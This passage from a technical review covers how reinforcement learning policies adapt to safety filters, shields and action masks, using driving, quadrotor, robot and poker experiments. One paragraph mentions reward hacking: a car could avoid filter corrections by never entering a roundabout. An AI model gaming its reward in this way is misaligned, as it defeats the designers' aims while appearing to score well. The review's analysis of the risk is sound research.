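On the left, the policy may propose any action and the filtered action determines the next state $s'$, while on the right the policy may choose only safe actions. The two sides are equal because the filter can output every safe action and no unsafe ones. When $\gamma$ is below 1, applying this step repeatedly leads to a single solution, so both problems have the same best return. If a policy's return behind the filter is slightly below the best, it is below the best safe policy's return by no more than the same amount.

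The proof also assumes that episodes start in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment and the filter don't change over time. The learning algorithm has to converge too, which PPO with a large neural network is not guaranteed to do.

The hardest condition to meet is that the filter must allow every safe action. Conservative filters block some safe actions, and *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes how they override a competent policy early and often. The quadrotor's filter is conservative because it requires the drone to be able to reach a known safe region within 0.4 seconds and leaves a margin for model error. The proof therefore doesn't show that 214.1 is close to the best safe return.

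Computing the largest safe set exactly is impractical beyond about six continuous dimensions, and the simulated drone's state has twelve. In their own driving tests, Oh and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the set. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and approved the action if the car could come to a stop. There were no violations with this filter across five seeds. Another filter, which relied directly on a learned safety score, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred when training without a filter.

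### Robots that learned to work with their filters

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the same question on harder tasks. In one, simulated four-legged robots raced past each other to opposite ends of a small field. A robot that fell, left the field or caused a collision lost at once. A policy trained behind a learned filter won 76.5% of its games.

Wu and colleagues compared it with policies from four other methods, which discouraged violations in training but used no filter. These policies won between 37% and 56% of their games. Adding the filter for the test raised the share of games without a violation by up to 22.4 percentage points, but no win rate changed by more than 7.4 points. This is surprising because a violation loses the game. They explain that the policies kept proposing unsafe actions, and the constant overrides made them play worse.

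The added filter did more harm in a second game, in which one robot attacked and the other defended, lowering the win rate for three of the four methods. The worst affected was the method that ended training episodes at the first violation. Its policy's win rate fell from 68.1% to 46.0%, with no improvement in safety. All four methods had exposed their policies to the safety rules during training, so only the filter was new. A policy trained without either the rules or the filter could do even worse.

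The policy trained behind the filter also played this second game on a real robot against a human. It succeeded in seven of ten rounds as attacker and seven of ten as defender, while the best rival succeeded in five and six. But even in the simulated race, the filter failed to prevent violations in 10% of the policy's games.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (*FAITH*, 2026) trained a policy and a neural safety filter together, then repeated the training without passing the policy's actions through the filter. On a simulated driving task, the return with the filter on fell from 19.20 to 8.96. On a simpler braking task, it fell only from −220.64 to −230.45, and the best possible score was −219.37. The comparison doesn't isolate the policy's effect, because the filter learned partly from data that the policy generated. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the larger number of unsafe proposals also made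 the filter harder to train.

### When to leave the policy alone

The simplest reason to leave the policy unchanged is that the filter lowers its return only slightly. An operator can measure this loss without training anything, by comparing returns before and after switching on the filter. If the base policy was already close to optimal, most of a small loss will be unavoidable or not worth recovering. In simulation, the quadrotor's 10% loss might be acceptable, especially as full retraining recovered only about two thirds of it. In real flight, where retraining raised the return by 20%, adaptation looks much more worthwhile.

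It also helps if the filter changes something the policy was trained to handle. Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinary walking policy on a simulated humanoid that had to stay out of protected areas. Without a filter, the policy earned a reward of 2,428 and stayed out of those areas in 80.4% of runs. With a hand-designed filter, the same policy earned 2,362 and stayed out in 99.7%. A policy trained through its own filter did only slightly better, earning 2,365 and staying out in 99.95%. The hand-designed filter adjusted the requested walking speed and direction but left the joint movements to the policy. Since the policy had been trained to follow such requests, the filter probably put it in few unfamiliar situations. Filters that alter the movements themselves may put a policy in many more, a problem that *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes for robots trained on demonstrations.

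Waiting can be enough if the restriction is brief. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) placed an agent in a small grid maze with a shield that replaced unsafe moves with a stop. When a gate on its route was closed for the first few steps, the unchanged agent waited and then took the shortest path. An agent retrained for the new maze took an average of 35% more steps than necessary across several starting points. But when new obstacles blocked the route permanently, the unchanged agent stood still indefinitely.

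Even then, a better shield may remove the need for retraining. The researchers gave the shield a model of the maze and let it look one step further ahead, recalculating the nearby action values with the unsafe moves removed. The agent got around the obstacles in only about 6% more steps than the shortest route. However, it needed more computation while running, taking 1.15 seconds per step compared with 0.72 for a retrained agent. This kind of planning would be much harder in larger or continuous environments.

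A policy can earn a good average return and still behave dangerously, so the operator should also watch how the machine moves. In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) tested two motion-tracking policies on a real humanoid that had to reach forward near a basketball. Neither policy had trained with the filter that kept the robot away from the ball. One made the robot thrash so violently that operators stopped five of ten trials, while the other completed all ten. Fine-tuning with the filter on stopped the thrashing. For the other policy, it reduced the time spent violating the restriction from 7.6% to 5.2% but increased the tracking error from 5.5 to 12.2 cm. That policy was better left unchanged if accurate movement mattered more than those brief violations.

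## Driving policies fine-tuned with the filter switched on

The most direct test of brief fine-tuning with a filter on used simulated traffic. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, took driving policies that often caused collisions, switched on a safety filter and briefly continued training. Afterwards the policies caused far fewer collisions, even with the filter off.

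An operator would adapt a deployed policy in the same way, but would be adding a different kind of restriction. These policies had lost reward for collisions from the start of their training, so the filter enforced an existing aim rather than forbidding something that had previously increased reward, as the ban on the delivery robot's shortcut did.

### A filter that always leaves room to stop

Each car follows a fixed route through a roundabout or an intersection. The policy proposes a speed and a steering angle ten times a second, and the software converts them into an acceleration and a steering rate. The speed limit is 50 km/h and maximum braking is 6 m/s², so a car at the limit needs about 16 m to stop. A filter that looks only one or two steps ahead may trigger braking too late.

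Xu and colleagues' filter predicts what would happen if the car carried out the proposed action once and then braked as hard as possible along its route, with the other cars braking too. The prediction runs until every car has stopped, and throughout it the cars must stay at least 10 cm apart and 2 cm from the edges of their lanes.

The filter also limits how quickly a car can use up its safety margin. Let $B(x)$ be the smallest spare distance, beyond the required clearance, that would occur if every car braked to a standstill from state $x$. An action that leads from $x_k$ to $x_{k+1}$ is acceptable if

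$$B(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\lambda)\,B(x_k)$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, a spare distance of 4 m may shrink to 2 m in one step, but no further. (Engineers call a function used in this way a control barrier function.) If the proposed action fails the test, the filter searches for the closest one that passes. If the search finds none, the car brakes fully.

If the cars could have stopped safely before a step, full braking always passes the filter. A group of cars that starts in such a state therefore never runs out of safe actions. The proof assumes that the model of the cars is exact, that all the cars cooperate, and that they exchange positions and routes without delay. It covers only the moments when the filter runs, not the tenth of a second between them.

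This filter's long lookahead greatly reduces collisions. In 60 test runs with unsafe policies, the filter prevented every collision, while a version with the same geometry but a one-step check allowed 0.61 collisions per kilometre.

### The training loop

All the cars share one policy, and a multi-agent version of PPO trains it. Each step of fine-tuning works as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action for each car, with some randomness so that it tries different things.
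2. The filter corrects any proposal that fails its test.
3. The simulator executes the corrected actions.
4. The training program records the proposed actions, and deducts a penalty from each car's reward in proportion to the size of its correction.
5. After 128 steps, PPO updates the policy.

Write $a$ for a car's acceleration and $\omega$ for its steering rate. The penalised reward is

$$r - \zeta\,\Delta t\left(\frac{|a_{\text{executed}} - a_{\text{proposed}}|}{v_{\max}} + \frac{|\omega_{\text{executed}} - \omega_{\text{proposed}}|}{\delta_{\max}}\right)$$

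where $\Delta t$ is the 0.1-second step, $v_{\max}$ is the speed limit, $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest steering angle, and the weight $\zeta$ is 3. Suppose the policy proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s² and the filter makes the car brake at 6 m/s² instead. The car's next speed is then 0.9 m/s lower than proposed, or 6.5% of the speed limit, and the penalty is about 0.19. The quadrotor study squared its corrections, so small ones cost almost nothing. Here, halving a correction only halves the penalty.

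### Collisions before and after fine-tuning

Xu and colleagues started from ten source policies, five trained on a roundabout map and five on an intersection map. They fine-tuned each policy separately on each map, which gave 20 runs for every setting they compared. Each run lasted 100 iterations of 128 steps in 16 parallel copies of the simulator. This totals 204,800 steps, equivalent to 5.7 hours of traffic, with 16 cars on the roundabout or 12 at the intersection.

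With the filter off, the source policies caused 0.89 ± 0.14 collisions per kilometre. After fine-tuning with the filter on, they caused 0.04 ± 0.01. Most of the improvement came within 40 iterations, or about 82,000 steps. No collisions occurred during fine-tuning.

The table compares this with other ways of fine-tuning the same policies. The middle column includes collisions caused by the random exploration that training requires.

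| Fine-tuning method | Collisions per km during fine-tuning | Collisions per km afterwards, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, original reward | 2.29 | 0.59 |
| No filter, penalty for failing the braking test | 0.96 | about 0.04 |
| One-step filter | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Filter with a fixed look-ahead | 0 | 0.07 |
| Shield that replaces unsafe actions with full braking | 0 | 0.04 |
| Filter by Xu and colleagues | 0 | 0.04 |

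The runs in the second row had no filter but penalised actions that would have failed its test, and the policies ended up just as safe. The filter itself may therefore not be what makes the policy safer. In the quadrotor study, most of the benefit also came from a simple penalty for breaking limits. The filter does add protection during training, which would matter a great deal if the fine-tuning took place on real roads.

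The crude shield in the fifth row did equally well, although with the source policies it made cars brake fully about 20 times as often as the filter did. An operator may therefore not need the best filter to train a safer policy, as long as the filter looks far enough ahead.

A rate of 0.04 is still one collision every 25 km. Nobody could let these policies drive without the filter.

### How much of the gain was ordinary further training

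Xu and colleagues chose unsafe source policies by stopping the original training after 100 of its 500 iterations, when the policies drove fast and collided often. Some of the improvement might therefore come from resuming unfinished training, whereas an operator would normally deploy a finished policy.

In the first row of the table, policies that continued training for the same number of steps with their original reward and no filter improved from 0.89 to 0.59. By this estimate, ordinary further training accounts for 0.30 of the 0.85 reduction, or about 35%. The remaining 65% comes from the filter and the penalty together. No run used the filter without the penalty, so the study can't separate their effects.

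Policies trained for all 500 iterations were not much safer either. They averaged 1.07 collisions per kilometre (0.86 on the map they had trained on and 1.27 on the other), compared with 1.39 for the source policies in the same kind of test. The extra 400 iterations took eight times as many steps as fine-tuning and reduced collisions much less, although they all took place on the policy's original map.

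The same ten policies scored 0.89 in one test and 1.39 in another, both before fine-tuning. The first test used three one-minute runs on each map and the second used eight minutes of traffic, but Xu and colleagues don't explain the gap. Collision rates evidently vary a lot between tests, though both starting rates are far above 0.04.

The study also roughly compares fine-tuning with full retraining. Ten policies trained from scratch, without a filter but with the penalty for failing the braking test, caused 0.05 collisions per kilometre on their own map. Their training took about 2 million steps, ten times as many as fine-tuning. Even including the source policies' training, the fine-tuned policies needed only 30% as many steps as those trained from scratch. These counts exclude the filter's computation, which takes about 13 milliseconds per step even if every car has its own processor.

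### No throughput figures with the filter on

In tests with the filter off, fine-tuning raised the number of cars reaching their exits from 0.86 to 1.02 per second. The policies therefore didn't become safer just by making the cars wait. But fully trained policies without a filter averaged 1.00, so ordinary training might explain this gain.

An operator who keeps the filter on needs a different comparison. When Xu and colleagues ran the unchanged source policies with the filter on, throughput rose from 0.87 to 1.20 cars per second. A car that collides in this simulator restarts on a new route and never reaches its exit, so preventing collisions raises throughput.

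The study doesn't report the fine-tuned policies' throughput with the filter on, so it could be above, below or equal to 1.20. Without that figure, readers can't calculate how much recoverable loss fine-tuning removed, or tell whether there was any.

In the study, the filter changed 6.1% of the fine-tuned policies' actions, down from 13.7%, and forced a car into full braking 0.23 times per 1,000 decisions, down from 3.1. Fewer corrections might make driving faster or smoother, but they could also result from more cautious driving.

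In one further test, Xu and colleagues did run fine-tuned policies with the filter on, using them to replace 1,264 human drivers recorded at the real roundabout. The policies had no collisions over 115 km and cut the median travel time from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. The test did not include policies without fine-tuning, so the result can't be attributed to fine-tuning.

The filter in the same test had no right-of-way rule, so the policies were as likely as not to enter the roundabout ahead of a car only 1.39 seconds away, whereas human drivers needed a gap of 3.89 seconds. In one case, a car already on the roundabout had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 m/s to let another in. The policies also drove with about four times as much jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) as the humans, because neither the reward nor the filter discouraged jerk.

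### No test on the other map

In half of the runs, Xu and colleagues moved a policy to a map it had never trained on. They didn't test those policies on their original map afterwards, so nobody knows whether learning the roundabout made them worse at the intersection. The results also combine both kinds of run, which hides any difference between policies that stayed on their old map and those that moved.

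There is reason to expect some loss, because driving skill transferred poorly between these two maps in the original training. Even the safest policies collided about 12 times as often on the unfamiliar map, with 0.59 collisions per kilometre against 0.05 on the familiar one. The game experiments described later directly measure how much fine-tuning can erase.

### Recording the proposed or the executed action

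Krasowski and colleagues compared four ways of recording a step in which the filter intervened: the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, the executed action, or both the penalised proposal and the executed action. They tested these on a simulated quadrotor with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds each. Recording the proposed action with a penalty earned the highest reward and led to the fewest interventions. A fixed penalty was enough, regardless of the size of the correction.

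Recording the executed action seems more natural, since that is what produced the reward. But PPO is an on-policy method, which means that it learns from actions its current policy has just chosen. Consider again a car whose policy proposes steering angles of around 30 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2, while the limit is 20. For a bell-shaped distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy-gradient update shifts the mean in proportion to

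$$\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,A(s,a)$$

where $A$ is the advantage of the recorded action. A typical proposal, one standard deviation from the mean, gives a first factor of 0.5 in size. The executed angle of 20 gives −2.5. The update is five times as large, because the policy would almost never have chosen that angle itself. Worse, if the step turned out badly, the advantage is negative and the update pushes the mean above 30, further into the forbidden range.

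In the quadrotor tests, recording executed actions helped when the filter projected each action to the nearest safe one, but hurt when it substituted a random safe action, which is usually a bigger change. Krasowski and colleagues recommend recording executed actions only for off-policy methods, which can learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* estimates values only for actions that the agents executed, then trains the policy to reproduce those actions, with more weight on the ones that turned out better than average. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records both the action the policy proposed and the action that was executed. Its policy learns from the proposed action and a penalty, while its model of the environment learns from the executed action, which determined what happened next.

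Penalties have drawbacks too. Krasowski and colleagues warn of reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, a car could avoid all corrections by never entering the roundabout, so the rise in throughput is an important check. Zhang and colleagues leave safety out of the task reward so that no penalty competes with the task. The filter affects what their policy learns only through its effect on the return.

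A third option is to add a term to the training objective that pulls each proposed action towards the filtered one, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026). This leaves the reward unchanged but requires a differentiable filter.

### Action aliasing

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* explains why training behind a filter often needs a correction like this. As with the quadrotor's filter, many unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action and the same return, which the paper calls action aliasing. An accurate estimate of a proposed action's value is therefore flat beyond the limit and provides no gradient to move the policy in either direction.

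This matters most when the best safe action is well inside the limit. Suppose the steering limit is again 20 degrees and the best angle is 15. A policy that proposes angles around 22 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2, will try an angle below 20 in 16% of cases, so it can learn that less steering is better. With the same standard deviation, a policy that proposes angles around 30 degrees will try one below 20 only about three times in ten million, so it will keep steering at 20 degrees even though the filter would allow 15.

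When an action has several components, the filter hides only part of the information, so the policy can still learn to move along the boundary of the safe region but not back towards it. The paper demonstrates this with a quadrotor that has two thrusts. After 50 updates based on a learned value estimate, the policy still proposed unsafe thrusts, and even the projected action was not the best safe one. Errors in the value estimate can help by accident because they make the flat region slightly uneven.

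A penalty on corrections removes the flat region. The policy then maximises

$$Q(s,a) - Q_{\text{pen}}(s,a)$$

where $Q_{\text{pen}}$ is the total of the penalties to expect from this step onwards. Because it includes later penalties, it also discourages earlier actions that lead to interventions. A term that only compares the current proposal with its correction lacks this foresight, and can bring a proposal back to the boundary but not inside it.

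The delivery robot shows why foresight helps. If the shield replaced the robot's proposed shortcut with the detour and deducted 1 from the reward, going left would be worth 2 − 0.98 = 1.02 instead of 2. The advantage of going right would rise from 3.8 to 4.73 and the first gradient from 0.19 to 0.24, so learning to go right would be about a quarter faster at first.

The same penalty can also steer the robot toward the worse route. If the right-hand corridor gave a reward of only 1.5, the robot would do best to go left and take the detour, for a reward of 2. With the penalty, going right looks better until the robot has learned to propose the detour itself, and by then it may rarely go left.

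*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* tested penalties on four tasks, with seven training runs for each setting. With A2C, a policy-gradient algorithm related to PPO, the penalties clearly improved the balancing of a pendulum and a quadrotor and slightly improved the control of a building's energy system. They slightly worsened performance in the fourth task, finding the shortest path around obstacles. The best safe path runs very close to the obstacles, so a penalty for approaching the limit discourages the agent from taking it. With another algorithm, heavily weighted penalties considerably worsened performance on the pendulum.

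Entering a busy roundabout resembles the obstacle task because the fastest safe entry uses nearly all of the available gap. A penalty might therefore slow the cars slightly, but checking this would require throughput figures with the filter on, which are missing.

Xu and colleagues' penalty does not remove every kind of aliasing. A car travelling at 10 m/s can gain at most 0.3 m/s in one step, so the software converts proposed speeds of 11 and 13 m/s into the same acceleration before they reach the filter, and both receive the same penalty.

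Oh and colleagues prove that training behind a perfect filter can reach the best safe return without a penalty. But their proof concerns the return that training eventually reaches. Fine-tuning is short, so it can fail just because the learning signal is weak.

### Alternating between reward, an old policy and new constraints

Earlier work handled these aims separately instead of combining them in one reward. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2021; first released in 2020) describes a method for learning from an old policy that may violate new constraints. Each iteration first changes the policy slightly to increase the reward. If the policy is then too far from the old one, a second step moves it back to within a certain distance. A third step moves it to the nearest policy predicted to satisfy the constraints.

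The permitted distance from the old policy starts small. If the latest iteration increased the constraint cost or lowered the reward, the method raises the distance $h_D$ for the next one:

$$h_D^{k+1} = h_D^{k} + v\left(J_C(\pi^k) - h_C\right)^2$$

Here $J_C$ is the expected cost of the current policy, $h_C$ is the highest cost allowed, and $v$ is a constant. A policy that misses the target by a wide margin can therefore move further from the old one. In a task where a simulated robot had to move in a circle without leaving a narrower safe area, training with this adjustable distance produced 2.3 times as much reward as training with a fixed one.

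Yang and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, including traffic lights that could stay red for at most seven seconds and a racing car that could brake at most five times. On average, it earned 40% more reward than competing methods and committed a tenth as many constraint violations. The old policy for the racing car imitated a human player and scored very poorly, but the new policy still learned to drive well. In the traffic light task, some competing methods earned more reward but broke the constraint.

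The new policy didn't start from the old one's parameters, so this was not fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues point out that operators may not have access to those parameters or may want a different network. They also warn that a policy that starts as a copy of a very confident one may never explore, like the delivery robot that goes right once in 1,000 trips. They didn't test ordinary fine-tuning for comparison.

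The constraints also differed in that each one limits the average total cost over an episode and does not forbid any single action. Setting the limit to zero would come close to a ban, but the third step relies on an approximation and could still allow some violations.

*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to policies that learn from demonstrations. The method alternates steps that improve performance with blocks of steps that correct unsafe outputs, so the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty weight.

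Staying close to the old policy may not protect its other abilities, because Yang and colleagues measure the distance only in states that the new policy visits during training. If the delivery robot trained in the first building and stopped going left, the measure would no longer detect changes in its behaviour at the junction, where the robot still needs the old choice in the second building.

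## Game-playing agents trained further after losing actions

The driving policies had always lost reward for the collisions that their filter prevented. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) instead removed actions that game-playing agents had learned to use, then trained the agents further. An operator who fine-tunes a deployed policy under a new ban follows the same order. The main differences are that, in the experiments, an adversary usually chose the removals to do as much harm as possible, and the agents' opponents kept learning too.

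### Poker with missing moves

Leduc poker is a two-player game with six cards, two in each of three ranks. Each player pays one chip and gets a private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up a shared card and a second round follows. Players can fold, call or raise. If nobody folds, a player whose private card matches the shared card wins. If neither card matches, the higher one wins. Kujur also built larger versions with five, ten and twenty ranks.

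The agents used DQN, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the action values. One network played both sides. It normally played 20,000 hands with every action available, then 10,000 more while a mask removed actions from the first player (30,000 and 12,500 in the largest game). Under targeted removal, a second network (the adversary) chose which action to remove in each situation and adjusted its choices every 500 hands to lower the first player's score.

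The table gives the first player's average result in chips per hand.

| Ranks | Decision situations | All actions | Random removal | Targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| 5 | 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| 10 | 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| 20 | 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

In the largest game, random removal lowered the agent's score by 0.54 chips per hand and targeted removal lowered it by 2.91. Kujur reports that the advantage of targeting grows with the size of the game, from 2.2 to 4.8 times, but these figures are ratios of the scores themselves. The ratios of the drops from the intact score are 2.3, 5.8, 6.0 and 5.4, from the smallest game to the largest, so they don't rise steadily after the first step. The most a player can lose in one hand also grows, from 13 chips to 41.

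Where actions disappear matters more than how many do. In a separate test on the smallest Leduc game, Kujur removed actions either at random or by the adversary's choice, in about 65 situations each time. The score was −1.03 with random removal and −2.32 when the adversary chose.

### Bans that cost nothing

In a second game, one agent tries to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid while another tries to catch it. Each can move in four directions or stay put. The first agent scored 0.70 with all its actions and 0.71 when the mask always removed "up". Random removal lowered its score to 0.04 and targeted removal to −0.58.

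Kujur explains that the agent reroutes when it loses "up". But on an ordinary grid, an agent that can't move up can't reach a higher row, so the goal was probably not above the start, and the old route may hardly have used "up".

In a third game, where two agents compete to collect items, removing "up" even raised the score by 0.32. A player can always ignore an action it doesn't need, so losing one could not raise its score if both sides played optimally. These agents must have been some way from optimal play.

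Operators don't choose safety restrictions to hurt performance, so targeted removal is a worst case. But random removal may be too optimistic. Operators often discover that an action is hazardous because the policy takes it often, which it does because the action earns reward. The performance loss from a real ban could therefore be anywhere between the two.

### Further training lowered the score

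In the smallest Leduc game, Kujur compared leaving the policy unchanged, continuing its training, and fully retraining it. These agents used ordinary Q-learning with a table of values.

| Training | Chips per hand |
|---|---|
| No mask | +0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Unchanged policy, mask on in the test only | −0.58 ± 0.18 |
| Continued training under the mask | −2.65 ± 0.30 |
| Retraining from scratch under the final mask | −2.71 ± 0.26 |

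The unchanged policy did best by a wide margin, probably because the opponent in the test-only case had never played against an agent with missing actions. During further training, the opponent could learn to exploit the missing actions. If an agent can't fold a weak card, for example, the opponent can raise whenever it holds a better one. A delivery robot doesn't face this problem, because the corridors it uses don't adapt to its behavior. Further training may therefore hurt programs that compete with other learners, such as automated bidders, but the result is little evidence about fine-tuning most machines.

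Sharing one network between the players may also have worsened the results. With separate networks, the DQN agent scored −1.53 under targeted removal, compared with −2.57 in the main experiment. A deployed policy wouldn't normally share its parameters with an opponent.

Kujur also tested whether the agents just needed more training, using the five-rank game and NFSP, a method that combines learning a best response with an average of past strategies. The agent's score fell from −0.06 to about −1.9 while the adversary was learning. Kujur then fixed the mask and trained the agent for another 15,000 hands. The score moved between −1.2 and −2.1 with no upward trend.

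### What a lack of recovery means

Kujur interprets these results as a failure to adapt, but the agents may already have been playing about as well as the mask allowed. To distinguish between these explanations, we need the best achievable score under the mask, which the study doesn't report.

For Kuhn poker, the smallest game in the study, it can be worked out by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player pays one chip, gets one card, and can only pass or bet one more chip, so removing either action forces the other. One mask that the adversary learned forces the first player to:

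- pass with a jack, then call if the opponent bets
- bet with a queen
- pass with a king, then fold if the opponent bets

The opponent's best reply is to bet after every pass and call the queen's bet only with a king. Over the six equally likely deals, the first player then gets −2, −2, +1, −2, −1 and −1, an average of −1.17. With all actions available and best play on both sides, the average is −0.06. The first player has no decisions left, so it cannot avoid any of this drop.

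Kujur measured −0.98 ± 0.07 in this game with every situation masked. If the opponent acted at random 15% of the time, as it did during training, the calculation would give −1.04, which is within the measured range.

The results for Leduc poker are harder to interpret because most masks leave two of the three actions. Continued training and retraining reached almost the same score, which suggests that what the agent had learned before the restriction wasn't the main obstacle. Either that score was close to the best possible or Q-learning couldn't find a better policy from either starting point. In another comparison on the same game, NFSP scored −1.58 under targeted removal and Q-learning scored −3.50. Each faced an adversary trained against it, so the masks differed, but the gap suggests that the learning method caused part of the loss.

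Counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard algorithm for solving small poker games, could settle the question if someone ran it on the masked game.

### Estimating the damage in advance

Kujur proposes a formula for the damage from a mask that leaves only one action, $a_f$, in a state $s$:

$$\text{loss} \ge \rho(s)\left[Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,a_f)\right]$$

Here $\rho(s)$ is the probability of reaching state $s$, $a^*$ is the best action there before the ban, and $Q$ gives the action values before the ban.

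The delivery robot is a counterexample. With optimal play it always reaches the junction, where the shortcut is worth 10 and the detour 2, so the formula predicts a loss of at least 8. But if the robot switches to the right-hand corridor, it earns 6 and loses only 4.

The formula goes wrong because it assumes that the agent behaves as before in all other states. If an episode visits the restricted state at most once, the product equals the loss of an optimal policy that is otherwise unchanged. An agent without an opponent can always keep that policy, so the product is an upper bound on the loss it has to accept, not a lower bound. With an opponent that learns, the loss can be larger or smaller than the product.

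The product of $\rho$ and the value gap is still useful for ranking possible bans before any further training. Kujur estimates $\rho$ from test games and the value gap from the learned action values. In Kuhn poker, masking the three situations with the largest products lowered the score to −0.29, compared with −0.22 for the learned adversary and −0.19 for random removal. But the product can't be used to predict how much of the loss is recoverable, because that depends on the alternatives earlier in the route.

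Developers could also prepare a policy for future bans. Kujur randomly removed actions during training, which improved the score under targeted removal from −2.45 to −1.82, although the spreads overlapped. Training with a set of persistent random masks didn't help. Kujur instead suggests preserving alternatives in the situations with the largest products.

### Masks in policy-gradient updates

In policy-gradient training, the score of a masked action receives no direct gradient, but only if the update uses the masked probabilities. A programmer might apply the mask when choosing an action but forget it when calculating the update.

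Suppose a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, a mask removes the first, and the agent takes the second, which has an advantage of 1. The correct update changes the three scores in proportion to 0, 0.33 and −0.33. An update that ignores the mask changes them in proportion to −0.97, 0.98 and −0.01.

The mistake in the second update lowers the forbidden action's score when the second action turns out well, and raises it by just as much when the second action turns out badly. With accurate advantages, these changes cancel out on average and only add noise.

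Huang and Ontañón tested this mistake in their strategy game. It made the policy change far more between updates than correct masking did. On the largest map, agents trained with the mistake needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for agents trained with correct masking.

Another experiment replaced the mask with a penalty for invalid actions. On all but the smallest map, the penalized agents earned a return of at most 1, while masked agents earned 40. A simple penalty had worked well in the driving experiments, where the policies could already drive. The agents in the strategy game started from scratch and rarely found a valid action that earned any reward.

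### Q-learning with the missing action removed

Q-learning needs the mask in a different place. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, restrict the maximum in the update to the permitted actions $A_R(s')$ of the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_R(s')} Q(s',a')\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. They illustrate the effect with an example much like the delivery robot. An unsafe route earns 3, a safe branch off that route earns 1, and a separate safe route earns 2. Applying the mask only after training gives 1, while applying it inside the update gives 2.

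For the delivery robot, the old value of going left is 10. It stays at 10 with the ordinary maximum, because the shortcut's value never changes, but with the restricted maximum each trip to the left moves it towards 2. At a learning rate of 0.1, it falls below 6 after seven trips, and the robot switches to the right-hand corridor. The switch is fast because the robot already has accurate values for the detour and the right-hand corridor.

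The operator may not need new trips, because Q-learning can learn from recorded actions and so can apply the restricted update to old logs. Kalweit and colleagues trained a lane-changing policy this way on recordings of German motorways.

Kujur describes restricting the DQN agents' choices to the permitted actions, but doesn't say whether the maximum in the update was restricted too. If it wasn't, the agents' value estimates still counted actions they could no longer take, which could partly explain the lack of recovery. Retraining from scratch wouldn't necessarily fix this. If a removed action's value starts at zero and never changes, it stays higher than the values of permitted actions that lose chips.

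Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, added a term to DQN's training loss to correct forbidden actions directly. With this term, the agent attempted fewer forbidden actions during training and learned faster.

The restricted maximum can also make learning unstable when a neural network or another approximation replaces the table. *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which every reward is zero, so every value should be zero. The approximation always makes the value of going right in the second state twice its value in the first. Suppose the first value is −5 and "right" is the only action left in the second state. The update then moves the first value towards −10. As the estimate falls, its target falls twice as far, so repeating this update sends the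 value towards minus infinity. With the ordinary maximum, the first value would settle at −4, which is also wrong. The paper proposes policy-gradient methods that converge under standard conditions, though possibly only to a local optimum.

### Restrictions that come and go

Some bans apply only part of the time. In *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets*, Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues (2018) prove that the best policy can then be a ranked list of actions for each state, with the agent taking the highest-ranked action available. The best ranking depends on how often actions will be available later, so a policy trained without the ban may rank actions wrongly if the ban applies often enough.

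For example, suppose the delivery robot's shortcut is open on a share $p$ of days, and the robot finds out whether it is open only at the junction. Going left returns $2 + 8p$ on average, so it beats the right-hand corridor only if $p$ is above 0.5. If the robot knows before it sets off, it can go left on open days and right on closed ones, which returns $6 + 4p$ on average. When the shortcut is open half the time, knowing early raises the average return from 6 to 8.

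*Sleeping Reinforcement Learning* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) proves that when action availability is random and independent at each step, an agent that sees the permitted actions before choosing can do at least as well as one that a controller overrides afterwards. In the paper's example, an agent at a gate can wait, with a penalty of 1, or try to pass, with a penalty of 2 if the controller stops it. If the gate is open half the time, the average penalty is 1 for an agent that can see whether it is open and 2 for one that can't. This advantage may disappear under a permanent ban, because the agent can learn where the ban applies.

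Changing restrictions need not make learning much slower. Regret is the total shortfall compared with the best policy for each episode's permitted actions. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, if the agent learns the permitted actions before each episode, regret over $K$ episodes grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{S A H^3 K \log L}$$

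up to further logarithmic factors. There are $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $L$ possible sets of restrictions. Without the $\log L$, this is the best possible rate for ordinary reinforcement learning. Going from two possible sets to a million raises the bound only about 4.5 times.

The method keeps a record of where each action leads. Before each episode, it recalculates the action values from the last step backwards, using only the permitted actions. Old data stays valid because banning an action doesn't change what the remaining actions do.

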